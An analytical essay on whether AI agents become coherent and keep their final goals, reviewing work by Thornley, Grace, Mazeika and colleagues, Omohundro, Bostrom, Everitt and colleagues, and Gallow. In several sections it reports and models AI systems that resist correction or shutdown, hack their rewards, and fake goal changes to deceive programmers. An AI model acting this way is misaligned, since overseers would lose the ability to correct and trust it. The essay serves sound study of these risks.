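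*A simple toy coherence theorem* covers a small case in which preferences concern final states rather than whole histories. If an agent's choices reveal no preference cycles among the states it could end up in, we can rank those states from least to most preferred and use each one's rank as its value. The agent's policy is then optimal for those values. Suppose it chooses paperclips over thumbtacks and staples over thumbtacks, but never has to choose between paperclips and staples. We could give thumbtacks 1, staples 2 and paperclips 3, or swap the last two values, and its behaviour would fit either way. We derive the values from the agent's choices, so we can't use the theorem to determine what an agent ought to choose.

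*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Training may provide that connection. If developers grade an AI system on outcomes, a system that runs in circles gets worse grades than one that doesn't, so training would soon remove a strong preference for circular trades. Animals that waste energy going in circles are at a similar disadvantage. This is a good reason to doubt that systems that prefer to twitch or trade in circles will be common. But the system cares about outcomes here because of the grading, and a developer could grade it on making paperclips or on making staples.

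### Whether agents have to satisfy the axioms

Thornley denies that any theorem establishes that sufficiently advanced agents will satisfy all four axioms to avoid repeatedly losing things they want. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects the axioms to a utility function but does not concern losses. Money-pump arguments do concern losses, but they need further assumptions, one of which Thornley thinks is probably false.

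His main target is Completeness. An agent that doesn't prefer either of two options might be indifferent between them, or it might have what he calls a preferential gap. We can find out which by making one option slightly better. If you are indifferent between two pots of $10, you will prefer whichever one gets an extra dollar. But suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. You may still have no preference after someone adds a dollar to the egg, and in that case you have a preferential gap.

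An agent with gaps in its preferences can be exploited, but its preferences don't force it to accept the trades that exploit it. Suppose it has no exchange rate between paperclips and staples. It might trade 100 paperclips for 100 staples, then trade the staples for 99 paperclips, since it has no preference between what it gives up and what it gets in either trade. It would then have lost a paperclip for nothing. Thornley suggests that the agent never choose anything it likes strictly less than an option it has already turned down. Having given up 100 paperclips, it would refuse the 99 and keep the staples.

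Thornley argues that this policy protects the agent from every money pump for Completeness and never makes it act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has published money-pump arguments for all four axioms, but Thornley points out that the arguments for the other three assume Completeness, so doubts about Completeness weaken them too.

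One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* calls the title plainly wrong and thinks a successful attack would need a stronger case against Completeness and against other versions of the exploitation argument. Some people use "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result showing that an agent which avoids a particular kind of self-defeat has a particular kind of consistency, and many results fit that description. But none of this shows that an agent which remembers the options it has turned down must have a rate at which it would trade paperclips for staples. If Thornley is right, an advanced agent could have any of the final goals that the theorem allows, or many others that no utility function describes.

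Harris summarises a similar criticism from the philosopher Adam Bales's paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?* Bales rejects three claims that would together let us predict how AI systems behave: that they will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what expected utility maximisers will do. We can doubt the first claim because a system that would lose $3 to a cunning trader loses nothing if it never meets one, and looking for every such weakness takes time and computing power. The third claim matters more for final goals. Someone who knows only that a system maximises expected utility can't predict whether it will build a paperclip factory or a hospital.

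Grace accepts that coherence doesn't make any behaviour impossible, but replies that it can make some behaviour more likely. Her example is an assistant bot that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for evening access, when the ordinary membership was $5. If the bot really wants gym access and savings, but weighs them differently from one choice to the next, then both it and its makers have a reason to change it, and it may lose out to more consistent competitors. This is so even though an observer could describe the bot as wanting exactly this sequence of purchases.

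Grace thinks it matters what is going on inside the agent. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple are happily chatting, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Only the second couple have a conflict to resolve, and they will probably drive off once they resolve it.

Grace guesses that a creature that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on something like twelve, and probably won't start wanting to ride a dolphin. If Grace is right, becoming coherent usually leaves an agent wanting a more consistent version of what it wanted before (a drift towards simpler goals would be a separate pressure). She also accepts that a creature which consistently values red balls at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days has nothing to fix, because its preferences, though strange, don't conflict.

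Grace qualifies how strong the force is, noting that hundreds of thousands of years of evolution have not made humans coherent and that the force may not act at all on an agent without anything like preferences. Her argument is compatible with Thornley's, because an agent with circular preferences can have an incentive to remove the circle even if an agent with gaps in its preferences has no incentive to fill them.

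### Whether this already refutes strong orthogonality

If there is a force towards coherence, it might seem to refute strong orthogonality. The argument is that maximising expected utility exactly takes far too much computation in a complicated world, so agents of limited intelligence will usually have preferences that fall short of full coherence. Highly intelligent agents will be closer to it, because they would otherwise be open to money pumps. On this argument, some combinations of intelligence and preferences are more awkward than others, so strong orthogonality is false. Even weak orthogonality is in doubt, since badly incoherent preferences might limit how intelligent an agent can be.

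The first part of this is plausible. If strong orthogonality means that every pattern of preferences goes equally well with every level of intelligence, the argument refutes it, provided the pressure to be consistent is real. But Yudkowsky's version is about whether agents that pursue a goal face any difficulty beyond achieving it, and "prefer A to B, B to C and C to A" doesn't describe a state of the world that anyone could try to achieve. The pressure to be consistent wouldn't change a coherent desire for paperclips. It is exactly the same for paperclips, staples and human welfare, so it can't make any of these goals harder to combine with intelligence than the others.

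The argument is stronger against the idea that a real agent could become far more intelligent and keep everything it now wants. If someone's preferences are circular, she can't keep them all and become coherent. Becoming coherent would change what she wants, but she could end up with any of several favourites, as the repairs to the machine at the start of this section show. This probably matters more for humans than for a machine designed with a single consistent goal.

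A second argument relies on the fact that differences between agents' beliefs and differences between their utilities can cancel out. Suppose one agent thinks rain and sun are equally likely. Plan X makes 10 paperclips if it rains and none otherwise, and plan Y makes 6 if it's sunny and none otherwise. The agent expects 5 paperclips from X and 3 from Y, so it chooses X. A second agent thinks rain is twice as likely as sun, but cares half as much about paperclips made in the rain as about those made in the sun. For this agent, X is worth ⅔ × 5, or about 3.3, and Y is worth ⅓ × 6, or 2. The ratio is the same as for the first agent, so the second also chooses X. The two would agree about any other pair of plans that depend on the weather.

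An observer therefore can't always tell from behaviour alone which part of an agent is belief and which is desire. Since we expect beliefs to change with intelligence, perhaps we should expect the same of what we call desires, but I don't find this argument persuasive as it stands. Two descriptions can divide the same behaviour differently between belief and desire without the behaviour depending on intelligence. Some of an agent's beliefs, such as starting assumptions that no evidence could ever test, might also be as free as its goals. The argument does show that "the agent keeps its utility function" is a less definite claim than it sounds for a mind that doesn't store its utilities separately.

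### Coherence in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for these patterns in large language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They then asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models which of two states they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they used an algorithm to pick the most informative ones. They asked each question several times in both orders to estimate the probability that a model would choose one state over the other.

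The next step was to see whether a utility function could reproduce the answers. The researchers gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and fitted these numbers so that

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The closer the fit, the more coherent the preferences.

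Larger models did better on nearly every measure. They gave more decisive answers, and a single utility function predicted their choices more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of preferences were circular, compared with a quarter if choices were random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average value of its prizes. When models had to work out the probabilities themselves, as with a future election, their errors in valuing lotteries tended to be smaller if they scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (correlation −67.6%). In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

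These results count against the view that models give unrelated answers to different questions. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from a model's internal activity, with more success in larger models, which suggests that the utilities are more than an observer's summary. Shah's recipe doesn't make the findings trivial either, because the 500 outcomes stayed the same from one question to the next, and a model with circular preferences would have looked incoherent.

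The method requires a model to answer "A" or "B" and gives it no way to indicate that it has no preference, so the test may miss the gaps that Thornley describes. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of Completeness, but a better test would improve one option slightly and check whether the answer changes. The questions also don't separate final goals from instrumental ones. In 20 small made-up scenarios, larger models tended to value some states for what they lead to, so a high utility for money or influence might not indicate a final goal.

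One result is evidence against coherence. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and larger sums later. As models got larger, their choices increasingly fitted hyperbolic discounting, a pattern common in humans in which the value of money falls steeply with delay at first and then more slowly. The researchers emphasise that this gives the distant future considerable weight. But it also tends to produce preference reversals. Suppose an agent divides every sum by 1 + 0.1t, where t is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,200 in three months, which it values at $923. If we push both payments back a year, it values them at $455 and $480 and prefers the $1,200. When the year is up it will change its mind, and someone could charge it for both decisions. The experiment didn't test for such reversals directly.

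### Why the models resemble one another

Mazeika and colleagues also compared the utilities of every pair of models and found that larger models had substantially more similar utilities, even across different model families. At first sight this looks like evidence that intelligence pushes agents towards particular goals.

However, coherence can't explain why models come to share particular preferences. If every one of a model's preferences were reversed, they would be circular exactly as often, a utility function would fit them equally well, and the model would handle lotteries just as consistently. Two models can therefore be equally coherent and have opposite preferences. If models become both more coherent and more alike, something else must determine which preferences they come to share.

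Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. Developers train large models on overlapping collections of human writing, and a bigger model may learn more of the values in it, as it does with facts. I think this is the most likely explanation, though the study doesn't test it. A good test would compare equally capable models trained on texts with very different values. Developers also later train their chatbots to have similar manners and opinions, which could have a similar effect.

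Some of the increase could come from better measurement. Suppose two models have identical underlying preferences, but half the variation in each one's measured utilities is random error. Their measured utilities will have a correlation of only about 0.5. If the error falls to a tenth, the correlation rises to about 0.9, although the underlying preferences haven't changed. Since smaller models give less consistent answers, this alone would make them look less alike.

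The values the models converged on also don't look like the product of wisdom. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It might deny these preferences if asked directly. The researchers estimated these figures by fitting curves to many separate choices, so they may not predict what the model would do in a real emergency. But if the figures are even roughly right, a model can become more consistent without correcting values that almost nobody would defend.

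Training could change those values. In a case study, Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly whose members were based on US census data. The model's political bias fell, even in situations outside its training. They also described futures in which a model's own preferences had been reversed, and found that larger models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences. They stress that this result doesn't show models actively resisting such changes.

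On this evidence, coherence affects the structure of an agent's goals much more than their content. It can force an agent with conflicting preferences to give some up, and it may rule out absolute priorities and unbounded utilities. But it gives a consistent paperclip maximiser no reason to want anything else.

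## Why an agent that can rewrite itself would keep its final goal

A consistent paperclip maximiser that can edit its own code could still delete its goal. The standard argument is that it wouldn't want to, because it still wants paperclips when it decides whether to make the edit, and it would probably stop making them if it stopped wanting them.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions for this reason. He calls this tendency a drive, meaning that it will be present unless somebody deliberately counteracts it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk based on the paper, he points out that changes to an agent's software last. A faster algorithm helps the agent for the rest of its existence, and an edit that subtly alters its goal does harm for just as long, judged by what the agent wants now.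 The agent therefore has a reason to study any edit closely before making it.

A self-modifying agent also has a reason to work out exactly what its goal is, since its builders may have left the goal implicit in an algorithm. The agent can foresee that its future versions will want to rewrite themselves too, and they are more likely to serve its present goal if it has stated that goal clearly. Omohundro illustrates the danger of a changed goal with an agent that loves books. If a random fault or a malicious arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would actively work against its old goal, which is worse than neglecting it.

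Bostrom makes much the same argument. An agent is more likely to bring about what it now wants if it goes on wanting it, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to its final goals. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people have good reasons to fill in their tax returns, for example, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom also thinks that keeping a final goal is in a sense more basic than staying alive. Suppose we offer the maximiser a choice between running forever as a cake maker and being replaced tonight by a better machine whose goal is to make paperclips. If the maximiser's only final goal is to make paperclips, it will choose to be replaced. Humans find this strange because survival is usually one of our final goals, but a program that can copy itself need not have a preference about which copy does the work.

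In the best-known illustration, described in the encyclopedia article *Instrumental convergence*, Gandhi has a final goal of never killing anyone, and somebody offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. He will probably refuse, because he knows he would be likely to kill people if he wanted to. He might be content after taking the pill, but he has to decide before taking it, while he still has the goal of never killing anyone.

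This example is a bit too persuasive, since most readers approve of Gandhi's goal. Anyone who believes that killing is wrong has a moral reason to refuse the pill, and an argument about nearly all intelligent agents can't depend on that reason. A better example is a murderer who cares only about killing and is offered a pill that would make him gentle. He should refuse too, because he wants to kill and knows that he would kill nobody if he were gentle.

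An agent with reason to preserve its goal may still have stronger reasons to risk or change it. Suppose a routine upgrade has a 10% chance of corrupting the maximiser's goal, and a corrupted goal would mean 90 fewer paperclips. Checking the upgrade first is worth up to 9 paperclips. If the check would itself mean 20 fewer paperclips, the maximiser will skip it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow complains that people often slide from claiming that something would be useful to an agent to claiming that the agent will pursue it. He gives the example that being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one because of the time it would take. Omohundro and Bostrom also allow for special cases in which an agent gains by changing its goal, for example to make a promise credible.

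### Three ways to judge a change of goal

Gandhi refuses the pill because he judges the future by his current goals, but an agent could judge it in another way. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines three kinds of agent and proves a theorem about each.

At each time step in their model, the agent acts on the world and picks the utility function it will have at the next step, which can be the one it already has. It then observes what happens. A utility function gives each history of actions and observations a score between 0 and 1. Each step's score counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is also between 0 and 1. The model lets agents make essentially any change to themselves at any time, which is more than most agents could do.

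Let u₁ be the utility function the agent has now, u₂ the one it will have after the first step, and so on. Let h₁, h₂, … be the history up to the end of each step. What Everitt and colleagues call a realistic agent tries to maximise the expected value of

u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …

It foresees that its future versions will act on whatever goals it gives them, but it scores the results by its present goal throughout. A hedonistic agent scores each step by the goal it will have by then:

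u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …

An ignorant agent uses the first sum, as a realistic agent does, but it predicts the future as if it would keep choosing actions in its present way whatever edits it makes. It may do this because it doesn't know that it can change itself. Engineers often assume that an agent's actions affect only the outside world, and agents designed on that assumption are typically ignorant in this sense.

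Suppose a machine that wants paperclips has one day to work. If it keeps its goal, it will make 100 paperclips. If it switches to wanting cakes, it will make 10 paperclips before the switch takes effect and 90 cakes afterwards. The machine judges both options by its present goal, which gives cakes no value. Keeping the goal is therefore worth 100 and switching is worth 10, so it keeps the goal.

If the machine judges each option by the goal it would have at the end of the day, keeping its goal is still worth 100, because it would still want paperclips. Switching is now worth 90, because it would want cakes and have 90 of them. So the machine still keeps its goal, but only just. It would switch if it could bake 110 cakes, or if the cake goal gave two points per cake, which would make 90 cakes worth 180. When an agent compares goals this way, its choice depends on how many points each goal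 assigns to outcomes.

A third option is a goal that gives a perfect score whatever happens. We assume that a machine with this goal makes nothing. To compare this goal with the other two, we score all three from 0 to 1, with 200 paperclips as a perfect score for the paperclip goal and 200 cakes as a perfect score for the cake goal.

| Choice | What happens | Score by present goal | Score by the goal it would then have | Score the ignorant agent expects |
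|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep wanting paperclips | 100 paperclips | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Switch to cakes | 10 paperclips, 90 cakes | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Switch to the goal that anything satisfies | Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The realistic machine keeps its goal and makes 100 paperclips. The hedonistic machine picks the third option and makes none. The ignorant machine expects to make 100 paperclips whatever it does to itself, so it is indifferent between the options. If it picked at random, it would make about 37 paperclips on average.

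### What the theorems establish

The first theorem generalises the hedonistic machine's choice. Suppose a utility function gives every possible history a score of 1. A hedonistic agent that switches to this function at once and keeps it gets a total of 1/(1 − γ), the highest any agent could get. With γ at 0.9, that total is 10, whereas an agent that kept a difficult goal and scored 0.5 at every step would get 5. The theorem establishes only that no other plan does better than switching. An agent that could score 1 at every step with its old goal would have no need to switch, though few goals are that easy to achieve.

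Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a generally intelligent program that plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards for winning. The interface has a bug that lets the program type a command to replace its own utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic program would use the command. It would then lose interest in chess, but it might try hard to survive and to stop anyone from restoring its old goal, which would bring back lower scores. Everitt and colleagues warn that such a program could be hard to stop. They also mention the more benign possibility that the program wouldn't care whether anyone shut it down, and leave open what determines which of the two happens.

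The second theorem shows that an ignorant agent gives two plans the same value if they differ only in how the agent edits itself. It therefore does not want to change its goal or to protect it. A Mars rover of this kind might drive into a rock and wreck its computer, because it predicts that it will carry on driving sensibly afterwards.

The third theorem is the one that supports Omohundro. If a realistic agent starts out choosing the best actions by its original goal, every later version of it will also choose the best actions by that goal. For the proof, suppose the agent is considering handing over to a version that would choose a worse action, by the original goal, after some observation it might make tomorrow. Keeping its present way of choosing would do at least as well after every other observation and strictly better after that one. Because the agent gives every observation some chance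 of happening, handing over has a lower expected value, so the agent won't do it. The same reasoning applies to every later day.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) had already reached the similar result that a self-modifying agent will not choose to change its utility function. But he assumed that an agent edits itself only when it expects a strict improvement. Even an ignorant agent is safe under that assumption, because it never expects an improvement and so never edits itself. Everitt and colleagues let their agents break ties arbitrarily, so an ignorant agent may ruin itself, while a realistic one still makes only harmless changes.

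Some of these harmless changes are odd. A realistic paperclip maximiser could swap its utility function for one that scores 1 whenever it does what a paperclip maximiser would do, and 0 otherwise. This is close to Shah's recipe for describing any behaviour as utility maximisation. The new function need not mention paperclips, but the agent would go on making them as before, so the theorem permits the swap. The agent could also start to value staples in any history where it has burned down its own factory, as long as it was never going to do so. The theorem protects only the agent's behaviour on the path it actually takes. If the test is whether the agent still gives up other things for paperclips, its final goal is the same, though someone reading its code might conclude that the goal had changed.

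The theorem also doesn't cover agents that keep their goals but pursue them in ways their builders didn't intend. The chess program might keep its goal of earning rewards and hack the chessboard to earn them without winning. Omohundro describes a similar case, in which a robot counts the games it has won in an internal register. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can increase the number directly and never play again. The robot still has its original final goal, but its builder specified the wrong one.

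Everitt and colleagues admit that part of their result is nearly a tautology, since an agent that picks whatever does best by its original goal will do well by that goal. The more useful lesson is that the argument requires an agent that foresees what its edits will do and judges the outcome by its current goal. Neither condition follows from intelligence in the sense of skill at finding means to ends. The hedonistic chess program could be a brilliant planner, and it would use that skill to find the command that changes its goal.

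Which of these agents real systems will resemble is an empirical question. Everitt and colleagues worry most about the hedonistic agent, because it may turn into one that cares only about surviving. They also point out that many AI systems are built around learning from rewards. But some language models have acted in ways that protect the values they acquired in training, much as an agent that judges the future by its present goals would.

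If designers give a realistic agent the wrong goal and try to correct it, the agent will resist. It may even resist learning. Suppose programmers want a household robot to serve its owner, and they rewrite its utility function every week as they find out more about her. This week the function rewards only tea. Next week's version might reward coffee, which would mean less tea, so the robot has a reason to block the update. The problem disappears if the robot has a fixed goal of giving the owner whatever she wants. It will then welcome the news that she prefers coffee, because only its instrumental goals have to change. A realistic agent might also stop experimenting if its designers had told it to experiment more than its present goal justifies.

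### Whether dropping a goal is a mistake

The argument so far depends on the assumption that an agent makes a mistake, by its own standards, if it drops a goal it could have kept. The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject this assumption in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025). They argue that instrumental rationality, which requires an agent to take the means to its ends, doesn't forbid it from dropping an end. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they don't predict that AI systems will drop their goals.

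In one of their examples, slightly simplified, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish the wall. She paints all through the first day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer cares about the wall, so she leaves it half painted.

Marian never had a goal that she was failing to pursue. On the first day she wanted the wall to be blue and was painting it. On the second day she did nothing about the wall, but she no longer wanted it painted, and nobody has to take the means to an end they don't have. It is therefore unclear when she was irrational. This is the timing problem, and if the argument is sound, it applies equally to an AI that edits its own goals.

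The obvious reply is that Marian went wrong on the first day, when she decided not to press the button. She wanted a blue wall then and knew she wouldn't get one unless she pressed it. Keeping the goal was a means to painting the wall, just as having enough paint was. If she had poured away the second day's paint, we would say that she failed to take the necessary means when she poured it away.

Southan, Ward and Semler anticipate this and answer that a goal is a special kind of means. If Marian pours away the paint, she wakes up on the second day with a goal she can't achieve. If she loses the goal instead, the wall stays unfinished, but she doesn't fail to achieve any goal she has at the time. On their view, it is normally irrational to set yourself up to fail, but not if you will no longer have the goal when the failure happens.

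This answer puts too much weight on the moment of failure. Someone can fail without being irrational, as when they take every sensible precaution and then have bad luck. Someone can also be careless and still succeed, as when a letter they posted without a stamp happens to arrive. Whether Marian was irrational depends on what she wanted and believed when she chose. She wanted the wall to be blue, and she believed it would not be if she didn't press the button.

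The answer also seems too permissive. Suppose a father's final goal is that his children be provided for after he dies. He knows that they will get nothing unless he signs his will, but he can't be bothered to sign it. By the time his children get nothing, he will be dead and have no goals, so he is never failing to achieve a goal he has at the time. Most people would still say that he acted irrationally, given what he wanted.

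Southan, Ward and Semler might have a better case if, as some philosophers think, the rule about means and ends says that you must either take the means to your end or give up the end. Marian would then comply by giving up the end. But even if she is allowed to give it up, it doesn't follow that she has any reason to, and as long as she wants the wall to be blue, she has a reason not to.

The dispute also depends on what exactly the agent wants. In another of the examples, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She drops the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. If she wanted as few refused slices as possible, dropping the goal led to one more refusal, which she could foresee. If she wanted only to act on her rule for as long as she had it, dropping the rule didn't conflict with what she wanted. An agent with goals of the second kind would have no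 reason to preserve them. An agent that looks only one step ahead would have no reason to preserve its goals either. Suppose two actions each make 10 paperclips now, and one of them also changes the agent's goal from paperclips to cakes. If the agent never considers what it will do afterwards, it will see no difference between them.

But a paperclip maximiser, as people usually imagine it, wants there to be paperclips, including any made after it has changed, and it compares 100 with 10 without consulting a theory of rationality. So the timing problem doesn't affect the theorem about realistic agents, though it does count against the broadest version of the argument. Omohundro and Bostrom hoped to predict what agents would do from little more than the fact that they pursue goals intelligently. An agent can pursue a goal intelligently from moment to moment without caring what happens to the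 goal later, and we'd need to know more about the agent to rule that out.

### Agents with randomly chosen desires

Gallow asks how often an agent would keep its desires if we knew nothing about what they were. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and represents her desires by a utility function over possible worlds. He treats this function as random and makes three main assumptions. First, we expect every world to satisfy her desires equally well. Second, for each world, she is as likely to like it a given amount more than expected as the same amount less. Third, how much she likes some worlds is independent of how much she likes any others.

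In a one-off choice between any two acts, these assumptions make Sia equally likely to prefer either one. Yet they favour keeping her desires, which is a little surprising.

In Gallow's example, Sia first decides whether to keep or change her desires, then chooses between two prizes, a and b. If she changes her desires, her new ones will make her choose a. Suppose for now that she cares only about which prize she gets. Then she never does better by changing. Half the time she prefers a, and she will get a whether or not she changes. The other half of the time she prefers b, and she should keep her desires so that she can choose b.

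But Sia might also like or dislike the change itself. Gallow allows for this by treating "keep and get a", "keep and get b" and "change and get a" as separate worlds, any of which she might like best. If she keeps her desires, she can choose between the first two, whereas if she changes them, she gets the third. She is therefore more likely to prefer keeping them, because her favorite of the three worlds is more likely to be one of the first two.

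Gallow concludes only that Sia is more than 50% likely to keep her desires. If we also assume that the three numbers come from the same distribution, each world has an equal chance of being her favourite, and she will keep her desires two times out of three. The advantage grows with the number of prizes. With nine prizes, keeping her desires gives her the best of nine worlds and changing them gives her just one, so under the same assumptions she would keep them 90% of the time. The reason is essentially Omohundro's, that Sia's present desires can guide her later choices only if she still has them.

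Gallow argues for the bias in one simple decision and expects it to carry over to many others, but he doesn't prove that it holds in general, and he has no natural way to say which decisions a superintelligence is likely to face. He also gives a case where it fails. Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pressing it changes her goal to pressing the right button, and pressing the right button changes her goal back. She can't press the left button even once without losing her goal for a while, so she has no instrumental reason to keep that goal.

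Gallow recognises that the assumption of random desires is also unrealistic, because developers train systems for particular tasks. He grants it to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms. He finds no similar bias towards survival, acquiring resources or self-improvement under this assumption, and he calls desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

### Which goals the argument protects

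Gallow's method comes close to replacing the agent's goal with every possible goal at once. His assumptions don't favour any desire over another, but the bias towards keeping desires still appears, so it can't depend on what the desires are about.

The rest of the argument also holds when one final goal is replaced with another, as it did for paperclips and thumbtacks. The killer and the gentle man each refuse the other's pill, and the theorem about realistic agents holds for any utility function that doesn't refer to the agent's edits. For the same reason, a paperclip-making agent wouldn't make the switch to preserving ecosystems that Lindenfors suggested. It might agree that ecosystems are worthier, but it would make fewer paperclips if it switched.

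Hedonistic agents are the exception. If they could edit themselves freely, those that began with very different goals would tend to end up with much the same one, which anything would satisfy. The argument doesn't extend to goals like providing cakes or human welfare, which take effort to achieve. Arguably, hedonistic agents never really wanted paperclips or chess victories, and wanted high scores all along. Either way, they would be a poor example of intelligence leading to better goals, since the goal they converge on is trivial.

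If an agent foresees the effects of its edits and cares now about what happens afterwards, the ability to modify itself tends to keep the content of its final goal fixed, but doesn't determine what that content is. This protects bad goals as well as good ones, so a builder who chose badly can't count on the agent to correct the mistake, and it may resist when someone else tries.

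## Final goals that are harder to keep through self-modification

Even an agent that foresees what its edits will do, and judges them by what it wants now, may fail to keep some final goals. A goal may conflict with the agent staying as it is, or other agents may treat the agent better if it changes. The agent may also be unable to check whether its successor shares its goal, or it may make mistakes.

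### Goals about the agent itself

In an earlier version of his paper, Armstrong stated the goal of being less efficient more bluntly, as "I want to be an idiot!" A superintelligence with this goal and full access to its own code could achieve it quickly.

Such an agent loses its intelligence, but not necessarily its goal. Wanting to be an idiot takes little memory, so the agent could still want this after becoming one. The example shows that an agent with this goal won't stay highly intelligent for long, but it doesn't show that intelligence changes what an agent wants.

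Even an agent that wants to be stupid may have reason to stay intelligent, depending on the details of its goal. Suppose it wants to spend as many days as possible being stupid. If it wrecks its mind today, somebody may repair it next week. If it first spends a year building machines that will guard it for a thousand years, it will get far more stupid days, so it has a good reason to stay intelligent for that year. Armstrong also mentions an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be an idiot. If it is clever enough to pretend convincingly, it can keep both its intelligence and its goal.

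Other goals are about the agent's own goals. Suppose a machine has no interest in baking cakes but wants to be an agent whose final goal is baking them. It will rewrite its goal at once, and from then on it will want to bake cakes. Bostrom's example of an agent that wants to be motivated by compassion works in the same way. The argument would work equally well with cruelty in place of compassion, so it doesn't favour any particular final goal.

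A final goal of never having the same final goal two days in a row is harder to keep. To satisfy it tomorrow, the machine has to replace it today, and the new goal may give the machine no reason to change again.

In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström considers four challenges, including self-referential contradictions. He finds them "far from conclusive" but thinks they justify some caution. That seems right for these cases, where the goals are unstable because they refer to the agent. A goal about paperclips doesn't have this problem. But goals about oneself may not be rare. Many people want to be wiser or kinder than they are, and an agent trained on human writing might want something similar.

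### Changing a goal to suit other agents

A paperclip maximiser that is still weaker than its programmers may make more paperclips if it starts to care about something else as well. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* opens with a story in which such a machine realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they would expect it to break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and what the programmers want, and later makes its code easier to read so that they can check the change.

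Here is the same choice with made-up numbers. If the programmers turn the machine off, it makes no paperclips. If it rewrites its goal, they leave it running and it makes 1 million. If it only pretends to rewrite its goal, it has a 10% chance of fooling them and making 5 million, for an expected 500,000. Rewriting is the best option by its old goal, so the machine rewrites it. With a 90% chance of fooling them, pretending would produce an expected 4.5 million, and the machine would keep its goal.

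An agent therefore has this kind of reason to change its goal only if the change would lead to more of what it wanted before, it cares how others will treat it, and they can at least partly see its goal. An agent far more powerful than everyone around it has little reason to care how they treat it, so it would normally keep its goal. The theorem about realistic agents assumes that nobody reacts to an agent's edits, so it doesn't cover the weaker machine.

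The new goal depends on who the other agents are and what they want. Bostrom notes that an agent might change its goals to satisfy other agents' preferences or to frustrate them. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies could visibly start to hate green paperclips, so that the enemies would make lots of them out of spite. In a negotiation over $100, an agent that can't bear to get less than $80 will probably get $80, but two such agents will get nothing.

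A series of goal changes can also leave an agent opposed to its original goal, even if each change looks like an improvement by the goal it has at the time. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser expect to end up with 100 of each item if they fight and 150 of each if they cooperate. To make their alliance binding, both adopt a goal that gives half a point for each paperclip and half a point for each thumbtack. They then unexpectedly meet a more powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. War would leave 40 of each item, which they score at 40. Giving in would leave 200 thumbtacks and no paperclips, which they score at 100. They give in, and the former paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips.

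It could have prevented this by also resolving never to make a later change that was worse by the standard of its original goal. But the thumbtack maximiser would have trusted it less if it had known that the old goal could still block changes.

But an agent may not need a new final goal to be trustworthy. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that follow updateless decision theory, which means they ask what they would have wanted to commit to before they knew which situation they would be in. Suppose a machine wants only paperclips, and Alice will help it only if she expects a reward afterwards. Once she has helped, an ordinary planner gains nothing by paying her, and if she foresees this she won't help. An updateless machine pays her without changing its goal, because a policy of paying is what gets her to help. This requires Alice to be able to predict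 that the machine will pay, but she would also have to verify a change of goal.

The need for trust does favour some goals over others. The argument fails if we replace keeping promises with breaking them, since nobody would reward an agent for breaking promises. So where agents depend on each other and can inspect each other's goals, many of them might come to value keeping their word for its own sake. But this does little to constrain their other goals, because a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker could both add this one. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* makes the stronger claim that agents would give up nearly all of their original goals under extreme competition, but this relies on competitors dying if they fall even slightly behind.

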